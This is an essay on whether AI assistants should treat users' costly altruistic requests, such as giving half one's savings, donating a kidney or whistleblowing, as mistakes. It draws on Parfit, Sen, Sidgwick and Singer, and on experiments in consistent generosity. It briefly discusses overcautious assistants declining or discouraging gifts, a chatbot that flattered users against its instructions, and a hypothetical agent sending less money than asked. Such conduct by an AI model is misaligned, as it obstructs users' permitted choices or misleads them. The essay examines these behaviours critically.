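# When AI assistants should treat a user's costly altruism as a mistake

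## Costly altruistic requests and what an assistant can do with them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that converse in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for the people who use them. People bring them homework and computer code, and also decisions about their own lives. Some of those decisions involve a sacrifice. A costly altruistic request is a request for help with an act that benefits others at a real cost or risk to the user. Three examples:

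- A woman has £40,000 in savings and wants to send half of it, £20,000, to a malaria charity. She asks for help with making the gift.
- A man wants to give one of his kidneys to a stranger. He asks how to put himself forward.
- An employee has discovered wrongdoing at work, say falsified safety records. He wants to report it, expects to lose his job as a result, and asks for help with the report.

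An assistant can treat a costly altruistic request as a choice to serve or as an error to correct. This matters in practice because people do hand such decisions to chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies how people use language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to risk quitting a job. In 68,000 prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations, this kind of use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The paper also analyses the chat histories of 52 volunteers. Many had not noticed how much they were handing over to chatbots, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis.

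### Six responses

An assistant has more options than yes and no. In rough order of how hard they push against the request, they are:

1. Carry out the request. The assistant walks the woman through the donation, finds the man a transplant centre, drafts the employee's report.
2. Ask a question. How long could she live on what is left? Has he talked to his family?
3. Add information. Under Gift Aid, a British tax scheme, a charity can claim an extra 25p on each pound from a donor who has paid enough tax. For £20,000 that is another £5,000, and the woman may never have heard of it.
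4. State disagreement. The assistant tells the employee that it thinks he should not send the report yet, and why.
5. Delay. The assistant holds off for a day, or until the user has spoken to someone.
6. Decline. The assistant does not help, and ideally makes that plain.

An assistant can combine these responses, for example by mentioning Gift Aid and then setting up the donation in the same reply. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, includes most of these responses in its proposed rules for AI advisers. The adviser would ask clarifying questions where it lacks context. It would query whether a very consequential decision should be made quickly or alone, and raise any further consideration openly, without passing it off as an answer to what the user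 asked. If it disagreed, it would say so briefly and then help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user. The exception is a request that would breach the assistant's rules against causing harm. The draft does not settle whether that exception covers a harm that the user knowingly accepts for someone else's sake, so it leaves open whether the adviser should help the kidney donor.

The order is only rough because the force of a response depends on how the assistant delivers it. Asking a woman "are you sure?" three times about her £20,000, for example, comes close to disagreeing with her. There is some evidence that asking can unsettle people. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, reanalysed a randomised trial in which some participants reflected on their careers with a chatbot and others worked through the same programme as a written survey. The chatbot group ended less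 committed to their plans and more doubtful. Harari coded all 17,930 turns of conversation from two studies and linked the doubt to repeated questioning. Each decision came up once in the survey, whereas the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up most doubtful. This link is a correlation, and people with shakier plans probably hesitate more and so get pressed more, but the comparison between the two groups is randomised.

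### Advice and execution

So far, the assistant has only needed to produce text. Many assistants can now also act by using tools, which are programs that search the web, send messages or operate other software. An assistant that works this way is usually called an agent. The woman's request is different if an agent has access to her bank account, because it may respond by transferring the money.

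In a conversation, an assistant's refusal does little to hinder the user, who can open the charity's website and give the money herself. Bad encouragement is also recoverable up to a point, because she still has to act on it and may reconsider before she does. An agent that pays at once removes that chance, so she can't catch an extra zero before the money is sent. But an agent can also impose a delay by holding the payment back, while an assistant in a chat can only advise her to wait.

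OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, asks for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to undo. One of its examples is sending an email, and the employee may well send the report that way. OpenAI's principles for agents, summarised in its *Model Release Notes*, compare the assistant to a consultant working under a contract. Under these principles, the assistant should stay within the actions and costs that the user has accepted, prefer reversible steps, and disclose irreversible ones.

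These rules are more about how an agent carries out a generous act than whether it should. The woman asked to part with £20,000, so that loss is not a side effect, but a missed rent payment would be if the agent drew on the wrong account. Confirming the payee and the amount is ordinary care that an agent would also owe her if she were buying a car, and it doesn't imply any doubt about her generosity.

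The distinction matters less for the kidney donation, because an agent can at most fill in a form or book an appointment. The man then meets doctors, who will decide for themselves whether he should donate.

### Three senses of "mistake"

An assistant often questions a request, warns the user or declines because it thinks the user may be making a mistake. A mistake is a choice that fails by some standard, but people who use the word seldom say which one. They may mean that the choice is bad for the user, who will end up poorer, less healthy or less secure. They may mean that it does not serve the user's own aims. Or they may mean that it does less good, counting everyone affected, than something else the user could do. Philosophers have defended each of these as the test of a rational choice, and an ordinary choice can pass one test and fail another.

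Suppose the woman spends £2,000 a month. Her £40,000 in savings would last twenty months without work, but only ten after the gift. The gift is then a mistake in terms of her interests, unless giving improves her own life enough to make up for the lost security. But suppose she has thought about this for a year and most wants the money to reduce the number of children who die of malaria. Keeping the extra ten months of security would then be a mistake in terms of her aims.

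A few changes to the facts move the verdicts around:

| What is true of the £20,000 gift | Bad for her? | Fails her own aims? | Does less good than an alternative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing malaria deaths is what she most wants, and she knows of no better charity because there is none | Yes, somewhat | No | No |
| She needs the money next year for a house deposit, which she cares about more and has forgotten to count | Yes | Yes | No |
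| Another charity would save more lives per pound, but she is giving in memory of a friend who worked for this one | Yes, somewhat | No | Yes |
| The "charity" is a fraudulent website | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fraud is the easiest case, because an assistant that spots the fake website can warn her without taking a view about how much a person owes to strangers or to herself. The forgotten deposit is nearly as easy, provided the assistant learns of it, since a reminder helps her by her own standards. The memorial gift is harder because she could do more good at no extra cost to herself, but she has a reason not to. An assistant might reasonably mention the other charity once, but if it kept pressing, it would be replacing her standard with its own.

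A gift can also be too small by a standard that counts everyone's good. If £20,000 does a great deal of good, £30,000 would probably do more, so by that standard alone the woman is wrong to keep so much. An assistant that questions large gifts but never small ones has therefore already chosen a standard. Most likely it is judging gifts by the user's interests, or guessing that most people's aims are close to their interests.

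In the employee's case, the three standards agree about who should receive the report. Suppose he plans to give it to the manager who falsified the records. He would lose his job, the manager would bury the report, and nobody would be safer. That plan is bad for him, defeats his purpose, and does less good than reporting to the regulator. If he reports to the regulator instead, the only remaining objection may be that he will still lose his job, which he knew when he asked.

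### How a language model becomes an assistant

Whether an assistant applies any of these standards depends on how its developer made it. Developers start with a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. They train it on an enormous quantity of writing, gradually adjusting the numbers inside it so that it gives higher probabilities to the text that came next. The model can then continue many kinds of text in many voices. Given the woman's message about her savings, it might produce sound advice, a letter from another donor, or a sneering reply like those on internet forums.

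A developer turns a language model into an assistant by training it further on conversations. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* describes its models as taking conversations as input and playing only one participant, the assistant. Often, the model then writes its own replies, people or other models score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the people scoring replies preferred cautious ones about money and health, the assistant will probably be cautious about organ donation too, even if no one wrote a rule about it or scored a conversation on it.

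Developers also write rules for their models. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec and tests them against it, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can lag behind the rules, teach behaviour that conflicts with them, and carry over to new situations in unintended ways. A developer's instructions to a finished model also have limits. The career chatbot in Harari's study was told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

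Every user of the model encounters the habits this process produces. A financial adviser who dislikes large donations affects a few hundred clients, who can also ask someone else. OpenAI says its systems have hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 50,000 people a year consult one model about gifts averaging £2,000, or £100 million in total. If a slight habit of caution reduced the average gift by 3%, charities would lose £3 million a year, though no single conversation would look odd. A slight habit of enthusiasm would increase donations, but some of the money would come from people who could not spare it.

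These figures are invented, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also raise the possibility that, with so many users, small systematic differences in advice could change how much people give. In their experiment, however, people deciding how to split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity gave about as much after talking to ChatGPT as after talking to another person or to no one. This is somewhat reassuring about small sums, but it tells us less about someone giving away half their savings, who may have much more reason to look for advice and act on it.

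Scale also matters because people in different situations can send the same message. OpenAI notes in its account of the Spec that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. The woman's message could have come from someone who has planned her gift for a year, someone recently bereaved who will want the money back by spring, or someone a fraudster is coaching over the phone. If they all type the same words, the model cannot tell them apart, so its way of answering is in effect a policy for the whole group. Declining protects the fraud victim but obstructs the planner. Asking a question might distinguish them, though it would somewhat annoy the planner, who has already answered it many times.

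Such a policy can fail through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training on approval encourages sycophancy because people tend to approve of agreement. A sycophantic assistant would call the woman's plan beautiful without asking about her rent.

An assistant can also fail through paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Steering the woman towards a better charity for the sake of the children it would save may be presumptuous, but it is not paternalism, because it is not done for her own good. Philosophers distinguish milder and stronger forms of paternalism by whether the person's choice was informed and voluntary.

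OpenAI's current rules address this risk. In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is support for human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model may point out that a user could come to regret an angry email, and may help the user think it over, but should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Under that rule, an agent could ask the woman whether ten months of savings is enough, but it could not send £5,000 instead of £20,000 on the grounds that it expected her to be grateful later.

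## Self-interest and a person's own aims as standards of rationality

The most obvious reason to call the woman's £20,000 gift a mistake is that it leaves her worse off. That counts against the gift only if people ought to do what is best for themselves. Philosophers call this view rational egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives a strict version, on which a person ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises their self-interest. A rational egoist can agree that the woman should keep her promises and be good to her neighbours, but only because this leaves her better off in the long run. The "ought" here concerns what is rational rather than what is moral, so a rational egoist can admire the gift as a moral act and still think that she has most reason to keep the money.

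What is best for the donor depends on what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes three kinds of theory. On a hedonistic theory, only happiness and suffering count. On a desire-fulfilment theory, her life goes better when she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out that she got it. On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge or the development of her abilities, are good for her whether or not she wants them. If the fulfilment of any desire is a benefit, and she wants fewer children to die of malaria, then the gift benefits her whenever it works, and an egoist has much less to object to. Desire theories therefore often count only a person's desires about her own life. On that narrower account, she has given up ten months of security, and the gift is a mistake unless she gets something in return, such as satisfaction or the good opinion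 of her friends.

Such returns are an odd justification for giving, though they are real and some donors may well end up better off. By that standard, if she would feel just as good after giving £2,000, the other £18,000 is wasted. If her friends' admiration is part of the return, giving anonymously is a mistake. And if a useless charity that writes charming letters would please her more than one that prevents deaths, she should give to the useless one. An assistant that reasoned this way would help her feel generous for as little money as possible, which isn't what she asked for.

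### Selfish motives and selfish reasons

Some people would say that the woman must be getting something out of it, because each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. This view, psychological egoism, is about people's motives, whereas rational egoism is about what they have reason to do. The two are hard to combine, since a rational egoist who criticizes the woman for knowingly sacrificing her own interests has to admit that people can do that.

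The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests psychological egoism on a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Some soldiers might do this to avoid years of guilt, but there is no reason to think all would, and a man who would feel guilty probably already cared about doing right. A psychological egoist can also respond that the soldier did what he most wanted and so served himself. By that test, a soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade is just as selfish as one who jumps on it, so we no longer learn anything about people from the theory.

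In experiments, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that people who felt more empathy for someone in need helped more, and then tested selfish explanations for this. High-empathy participants helped no less when they had an easy way to end their own discomfort without helping. They also helped no less when they believed that nobody would know what they did, or that few others had volunteered, which should have made refusing feel less shameful. Participants may have doubted that leaving the room would end their discomfort, but the results are still hard for a psychological egoist to explain.

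A weaker view, the philosopher Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism", is plausible. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the cost is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. If this is true, the woman is unusual, but that doesn't make her mistaken.

### Parfit's attack from two sides

In the second part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues against rational egoism, which he calls the Self-interest Theory, and notes that it has two rivals. Morality often requires a person to put others first. The present-aim standard requires her to do whatever best serves what she now wants or values, which may or may not be her own good. Critics had usually attacked the theory from one side at a time, and under different names. Parfit (1982) remarks in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that moralists call it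 Egoism, while followers of the philosopher David Hume call it Prudence. An assistant that advises the woman to keep her savings will presumably also use the word prudence.

Parfit begins with a case in which both rivals disagree with the rational egoist. He imagines choosing a painful death that will save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and most wants to save them. If he had refused, he would have felt no remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. These details rule out the hidden benefits to himself that a psychological egoist would look for, so the rational egoist has to call the act irrational.

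An egoist who calls costly altruism irrational must also criticize the desire behind it. If a desire to save others is no less rational than concern for oneself, and a well-informed person wants this more than anything, it is hard to see how acting on it could be irrational. So the egoist must hold that self-concern is supremely rational, meaning that nobody may rationally care as much about anything else. Parfit thinks this claim is plainly too strong, though he admits that he cannot prove it. Some people care more about helping others, creating a masterpiece or making a scientific discovery than about their own interests, and they do not seem irrational.

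An egoist might avoid that claim by appealing to time. Suppose the woman will want a house deposit next year. She will then have a reason to wish she had kept the money, and the egoist argues that she therefore has that reason now. On this view, reasons carry over from one time to another, and the present-aim standard mistakenly leaves out future ones.

But a child who will catch malaria next year has, or will have, a reason to want the woman's money spent on preventing it. If the egoist answers that this reason is the child's and not hers, she can reply in the same way that the deposit will give her a reason next year but doesn't give her one now. Whoever makes a choice is a particular person choosing at a particular time. Egoism allows the chooser to favour herself over other people but not the present over the future. Parfit argues that a theory should treat these two preferences alike,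 allowing both, as the present-aim standard does, or neither, as an impartial morality does.

Parfit raises a worse problem for the egoist in the part of the book headed "A Suicidal Argument". The egoist's best argument for prudence is that a pain next year will hurt just as much as a pain today. But a pain in somebody else's body also hurts just as much as one in mine. If the argument shows that I should care equally about all times, it seems to show that I should also care equally about all people, which egoism denies.

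He also makes the point about time with a story about a donor. For fifty years, a man's two strongest desires are that Venice should survive and that he should help to save it, and he pays regularly into a fund. Then, with only a few years left to live, he stops caring. If all the desires in his life count equally, whenever he has them, fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh everything he will want from now on, which would make it irrational for him to stop paying. Hardly anyone will accept that. Yet an egoist who says that the man can ignore his old desires because they are past has conceded that timing matters, and now needs some other reason why future desires should count in full. The story is a problem only for egoists who think that a good life consists in getting what you want. A hedonist can dismiss it, since nobody can now improve the man's past experiences.

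### Replies for the egoist

Defenders of the self-interest theory can reply by keeping their position without further argument. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, rejects the theory but does not think they owe anyone a special argument for treating persons and times differently, since every theory treats some differences as important and others as unimportant. Parfit himself gives pain a rational importance that he would not give the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for this. Both sides ultimately rely on what seems obvious to them.

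This is a fair point about the analogy between "I" and "now", and I would not rest much weight on that analogy alone.

It doesn't affect the case of the heroic death, which never relied on the analogy. The egoist still has to call the man irrational, and almost nobody finds that obvious.

A better reply concerns who gets the benefit. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) describes the traditional case for caring equally about all parts of one's life, which is that a person who gives something up now for a greater good later gets that good herself. If the woman goes without holidays to buy a house, she gets to live in it, but if she goes without them so that a child survives malaria, the child benefits instead of her. John Rawls and Robert Nozick used this thought against utilitarians, who would trade one person's loss for another's larger gain as if the two people were stages of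 a single life. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons, and it gives an egoist the relevant difference between other times and other people that Parfit asked for.

Nozick objected to imposing a sacrifice on someone because the victim gets no "overbalancing good" in return and "no one is entitled to force this upon him". That is an excellent reason not to take £20,000 from the woman's account to prevent malaria, but she is offering the money. To conclude that her gift is irrational, an egoist must also assume that nobody should accept a loss without compensation, which is the point in dispute.

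Parfit also attacks the idea of repayment with an argument about personal identity. Suppose surgeons could put each half of my brain into a new body, and both resulting people had my memories and character. They cannot both be me, since they are two people, but it would be reasonable for me to care specially about each of them. So perhaps what matters is psychological connection, not identity. Such connections weaken over time, and a woman of thirty may have few to herself at eighty. Critics answer that an unbroken chain of overlapping connections is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges such thought experiments indecisive because people's intuitions about them differ.

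The same entry gives a much simpler objection, which it traces to A. C. Ewing. An egoist has to say that a child's drowning is a reason to pull her out only if the rescuer would gain something. Most people who accept self-interest as a reason think there are other reasons too, and an egoist has to explain why none of them counts. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject rational egoism, partly because of Parfit's arguments. An assistant that treats a gift as an error merely because the donor will be poorer is therefore relying on a standard that few philosophers still defend.

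### What the person wants now

The present-aim standard has many more defenders. Its classic source is Hume, who held that reason can judge beliefs but not desires. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to choose my total ruin" to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease, which is a far more extreme choice than giving £20,000 for malaria prevention.

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the standard. On the instrumental version, it is rational for a person to do what would best fulfil her present desires. On the deliberative version, it is rational for her to do what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. A gift to a fraudulent charity can be a mistake on this version, as can a gift from someone who has forgotten that she needs a deposit, because better information would change what the giver wants. On the critical version, some desires are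 irrational however well informed they are.

One of Parfit's examples of irrational concern is a generous man who gives freely to the victims of any fire or flood within a mile of his home but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. He cares that much less about people past the line, and isn't just using it to limit his spending. Parfit thinks the man is open to criticism for drawing a line at exactly one mile, which is arbitrary even though caring more about one's own community is common and defensible.

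The critical version also addresses the worry that Hume's view is too permissive. As Chappell points out, a pure desire theory implies that someone who doesn't care about her own future agony has no present reason to avoid it, which is hard to believe. Parfit's preferred standard can require a person to care about her own future, and to care equally about all of it, without requiring her to care about it more than anything else. The woman could easily meet that requirement, since she has kept £20,000 and ten months of living costs. Someone who gave away everything and didn't care how she would eat might not meet it.

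Regretting a large gift does not by itself show that giving it was a mistake. Parfit imagines borrowing a large sum to help people in great distress, knowing that he will have to repay it through years in a profession he detests. Later he meets other people in distress and wants to help them more because he sees their suffering more vividly, though their claim is no better. He cannot borrow again, so he regrets the first gift. It was still rational, given what he wanted when he made it. The woman's regret would be evidence of a mistake if it came from something that she could have known and overlooked, but not if it came from a change in what she cared about.

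Modern decision theory gives Hume's restraint a mathematical form. Suppose a person can compare any two options (the axiom of completeness) and her comparisons do not run in a circle (transitivity). Then, for a finite set of options, a theorist can give each one a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, theorists add further axioms. The best known is independence, which requires that if she prefers a gift to charity A over one to charity B, she also prefers a one-in-ten chance of the first to a one-in-ten chance of the second, when everything else is equal. Someone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

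The axioms place no limit on what she prefers. Her utilities may depend on her bank balance, the number of children alive in Malawi, or both. But the axioms rule out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring a gift of £20,000 to one of £10,000, a gift of £10,000 to none, and no gift to one of £20,000. Whichever she chose, she would prefer another option. This is irrational only if she has all three preferences at the same time. If on Monday she wanted to give £20,000 and on Friday she wanted to give nothing, she may have changed her mind.

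### Consistent generosity

Economists have tested whether generous people meet such a standard. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another anonymous participant. Each volunteer made at least eight decisions, which varied in the number of tokens and in how many points a token was worth to each person. Passing a token could triple its value or cut it to a third. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random, so the choices involved real money.

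The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is a consistency condition on a person's choices. If she picks A when she could have afforded B, her choice reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. She then violates the axiom if, on another occasion, she picks B when she could have had A with money to spare. The axiom also covers longer chains, in which she picks A over B, B over C, and so on. If her choices satisfy GARP, some well-behaved ranking of outcomes could have produced them.

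Two of the experiment's budgets can illustrate a failure. The choices below are invented:

| | 60 tokens, worth 1 point to whoever gets them | 40 tokens, worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She chooses | 21 points for herself, 39 for the other | 36 for herself, 12 for the other |
| She could have had | 48 for herself, 12 for the other | 27 for herself, 39 for the other |

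With 60 tokens, she could keep 48 and give the other person 12, but she chooses 21 for herself and 39 for the other person. Since 48 and 12 gives her more than 36 and 12 and the other person the same, she must prefer 21 and 39 to 36 and 12. With 40 tokens, she chooses 36 and 12 over 27 and 39. Since 27 and 39 gives her more than 21 and 39 and the other person the same, she must also prefer 36 and 12 to 21 and 39. These two preferences contradict each other, so her choices don't fit any ranking that treats more money as better.

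A person would pass the test by keeping everything in both decisions or by splitting the points equally. An equal split means passing 30 tokens in the first decision and 10 in the second, which gives each person 30 points both times.

Of the 176 volunteers, 158 never violated the axioms. Of the 18 who did, 14 would have passed after a vanishingly small change to their choices, and only three had serious violations. Andreoni and Miller therefore count over 98% of the volunteers as consistent. The test was hard to pass by luck. When they simulated people who chose at random, 78% failed with eight decisions and about 95% failed with the eleven that the last group faced.

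Volunteers with quite different aims made consistent choices. Forty kept every token in every decision. Another 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which maximised the total. In an extra task, 34 volunteers could shrink both people's payoffs together, and eight did so, mostly when the other person stood to get much more. Four of those eight were still consistent. A spiteful person can pass the test as readily as a generous one because it measures only how choices fit together.

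In a later review also titled *Giving According to GARP*, Eckel notes that researchers have used the method many times since, and that giving responds to price and income much as ordinary purchases do. The stakes in the original experiment were small, with average earnings of under $10 in most sessions, so it does not show that people who give away half their savings are equally consistent. It does undermine the idea that generosity is a kind of confusion. A single request also reveals little, because a lone gift of £20,000 has no other choice to conflict with and so cannot violate GARP.

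### Commitment

Andreoni and Miller open their paper by asking whether unselfish behaviour is "indeed self-interested", and then treat this as the question of whether consistent preferences could have produced it. Those are different questions, and the economist Amartya Sen had complained about treating them as the same a quarter-century earlier.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is knowing that someone is being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, that is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you feel better. If the knowledge doesn't make you worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may feel better afterwards, but that isn't why she acts.

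Sympathy is easy to fit into a model of preference satisfaction. The woman reads about malaria, feels wretched, gives, and feels less wretched. One ranking of outcomes can record what she chooses, what she wants and what is good for her, because the three agree. Commitment, in Sen's phrase, "drives a wedge" between a person's choice and her welfare. Suppose the employee with the falsified safety records dreads reporting them, expects no relief from doing so, and would sleep well if he kept quiet. He reports them anyway because people could get hurt and he thinks he should.

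An economist can still write down a utility function that ranks reporting above silence, and it will describe the employee's choices correctly if his other choices are consistent. But the higher number no longer means that he is better off. If the economist insists that utility measures welfare, the model treats the employee's principled choice as a failure to maximise utility. One could keep separate rankings for his choices and his welfare, but then a theory based only on how well his preferences are satisfied must specify which ranking counts as his preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* even describes commitment as choosing an outcome that one does not subjectively prefer. If "preference" is used broadly, as Parfit uses "desire" to cover projects and aims, the employee does prefer to report, and the present-aim standard does not count his choice as irrational.

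This affects which questions an adviser should ask. "How will you feel afterwards?" is a good question for someone moved by sympathy, but the employee could truthfully answer "worse" without that being a reason to stop.

### Why self-interest still passes for rationality

A large gift still strikes people as irrational, even though philosophers have mostly abandoned rational egoism and economists can easily model generosity. The wider culture commonly equates rationality with self-interest, as Chappell observes, and it has done so for a long time.

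For more than two thousand years, people have taught that it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself. Parfit traces this view partly to religion, since most people who accepted it also expected an afterlife or a rebirth. On that assumption, morality and self-interest never really conflict. A Christian writer could call a ruinous gift both praiseworthy and prudent, because the donor would be rewarded after death. Without an afterlife, the donor gets no such reward, but the teaching about rationality has survived. Parfit concludes that the view's intuitive appeal is poor evidence for it, since the teaching may have produced the intuition.

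He also thinks that everyday decisions make egoism seem more plausible than it is. When a man decides whether to go to the dentist, his choice affects hardly anyone else, so what is best for him is also best for everyone concerned. Egoism and impartial concern therefore support the same choice, but people credit it to egoism. Someone used to judging such decisions may apply the same test to the woman's gift, where it no longer fits because her choice also affects children.

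Evolution may also help explain why rational egoism seems true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that believing in rational egoism would help people survive and reproduce whether or not it was true, so the fact that it seems true is weak evidence for it. The argument's weak point is that natural selection should favour sacrifices for one's family, which egoism often forbids. The entry adds that very few people believe each person ought to serve only herself.

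If people do treat rationality and self-interest as the same thing, the wording of a request could matter. A woman who asks an assistant whether it is rational to give away £20,000 might get an answer about her savings, when she wanted to know whether the plan made sense given what she cares about.

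## Impartial standards and the permission to put oneself first

Rejecting rational egoism leaves open how much a person's own interests count when they conflict with other people's. The woman's £20,000 could buy her ten months of security. If a malaria charity prevents one child's death for every £4,000 (an invented figure), the same money could save five children. Impartialism is the view that everyone's good gives a person equally strong reasons, so it doesn't matter that the security would be her own. By that standard, her gift is easy to justify, and keeping the other £20,000 is harder to justify.

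### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), asked how anyone could persuade an egoist to aim at everybody's happiness. One argument works on an egoist who says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because he has to admit that other people's happiness is good from that point of view too. But an egoist can instead claim only that his own happiness is the right aim for him. Sidgwick could not argue him out of this position, because the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental".

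Egoism does not prevail either, since Sidgwick also found it self-evident that other people's happiness is as worthy of pursuit as one's own. But someone can accept that principle and still think it irrational to sacrifice her own happiness to it, a view Sidgwick held and attributed to common sense. Philosophers call the resulting deadlock the dualism of practical reason. *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) explains that when self-interest and the general good conflict, there is no stronger reason to follow one than the other.

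Sidgwick hoped to show that duty and self-interest never really conflict. Earlier utilitarians, who held that people should produce as much happiness as possible overall, had mostly relied on the rewards of good conduct and the penalties of bad to make the two agree. Those rewards don't reach an employee who reports falsified safety records, loses his job and gets no thanks. A just God could compensate him, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could prove there was one. Without such a guarantee, he wrote in the first edition, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos". *The sanctions of utilitarianism* quotes the line as his confession that the whole work had failed.

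If Sidgwick was right, neither giving the £20,000 nor keeping it is a mistake, but an adviser also has no answer for a woman who asks which she should do. The dualism is also implausible in extreme cases. If the two principles cannot be ranked, someone who lets five children die to avoid a minute's discomfort is no less rational than someone who saves them.

### Singer's argument

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for an impartial answer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

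1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they morally ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money to aid agencies, and most of what they would otherwise buy is not of comparable moral importance.
4. So they morally ought to give the money.

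Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* presents the second premise as the core of Singer's essay. Singer supports it with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer argues that it would make no moral difference if the child were far away, or if other people could help and didn't.

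By this standard, ten months of security is not comparable to five lives, so the woman ought to give the £20,000. The same reasoning applies to her other £20,000, which would save five more children, unless poverty would stop her from earning and giving later. Her mistake may be that she plans to give only half, and an assistant that talked her down to £2,000 would make things much worse. Singer also states a weaker principle, on which people need not give up anything morally significant, so the woman could perhaps keep enough to be sure of a home.

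Most critics reject one of the premises, usually the second, because poverty calls for repeated help rather than the single rescue in the pond example. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, argues instead that Singer's common-sense arguments are invalid, so the conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true. Luczak reconstructs a valid version but finds that it has significant drawbacks.

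Singer's "ought" is also moral. The woman could agree that morality requires the gift and still ask, as Sidgwick did, whether she has most reason to do what morality requires.

### Evolution as a tie-breaker

Forty years later, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to answer that question in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They argue that evolutionary theory can resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality. They developed the argument in a book, *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

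De Lazari-Radek and Singer start with an evolutionary debunking argument against egoism, that people would have evolved to find self-concern rational whether or not it was. Natural selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers, because anyone who felt it would have spent food and effort on other people's children. The belief that everyone's good matters equally therefore needs another explanation, and they propose that people see its truth by reasoning. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, but it also lets people grasp truths that have no survival value. If they are right, the evolutionary argument undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence.

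Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a later paper with the same title, doubts that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism any more than impartiality. Since selection also favours concern for relatives, it should produce neither pure egoists nor purely impartial people. And even if believing in egoism was useful to our ancestors, the belief could still be true. Arithmetic was useful to them too, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also attacks the debunking of egoism.

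A more damaging objection is that the debunking argument also undermines impartial benevolence. The aim of impartial benevolence is to relieve suffering, so it depends on the belief that suffering is bad. Evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains self-concern, since an animal that didn't mind pain would soon have injured itself. If such an explanation discredits a belief, benevolence loses its purpose along with egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad, whatever evolution had to do with it. But then an egoist can say that he sees just as directly that he has special reason to avoid his own pain. So I don't think the debunking argument favors impartial benevolence over egoism.

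Crisp has nevertheless moved towards impartiality, for a different reason. He imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of one are willing to throw away welfare for no reason. Those of the other are entirely unselfish and give no extra weight to their own benefits. The first group seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality. This helps the woman, because it suggests that ignoring one's own interests need not be a failure of reason. It gives much less support for telling a reluctant donor that she is irrational to keep her money. Crisp also thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally able colleagues disagree with them, as they do here.

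### Sufficient reasons and supererogation

Parfit's later book, *On What Matters* (2011), takes a middle position between Sidgwick and Singer. It depends on a distinction between sufficient and decisive reasons. A person has sufficient reason to do something if she has no stronger reason to do anything else. Her reason is decisive if it is stronger than her reasons to do anything else. Parfit holds that when one act would be better impartially and another would be better for the person or those close to her, she often has sufficient reason to do either. The woman could then rationally give or keep the £20,000.

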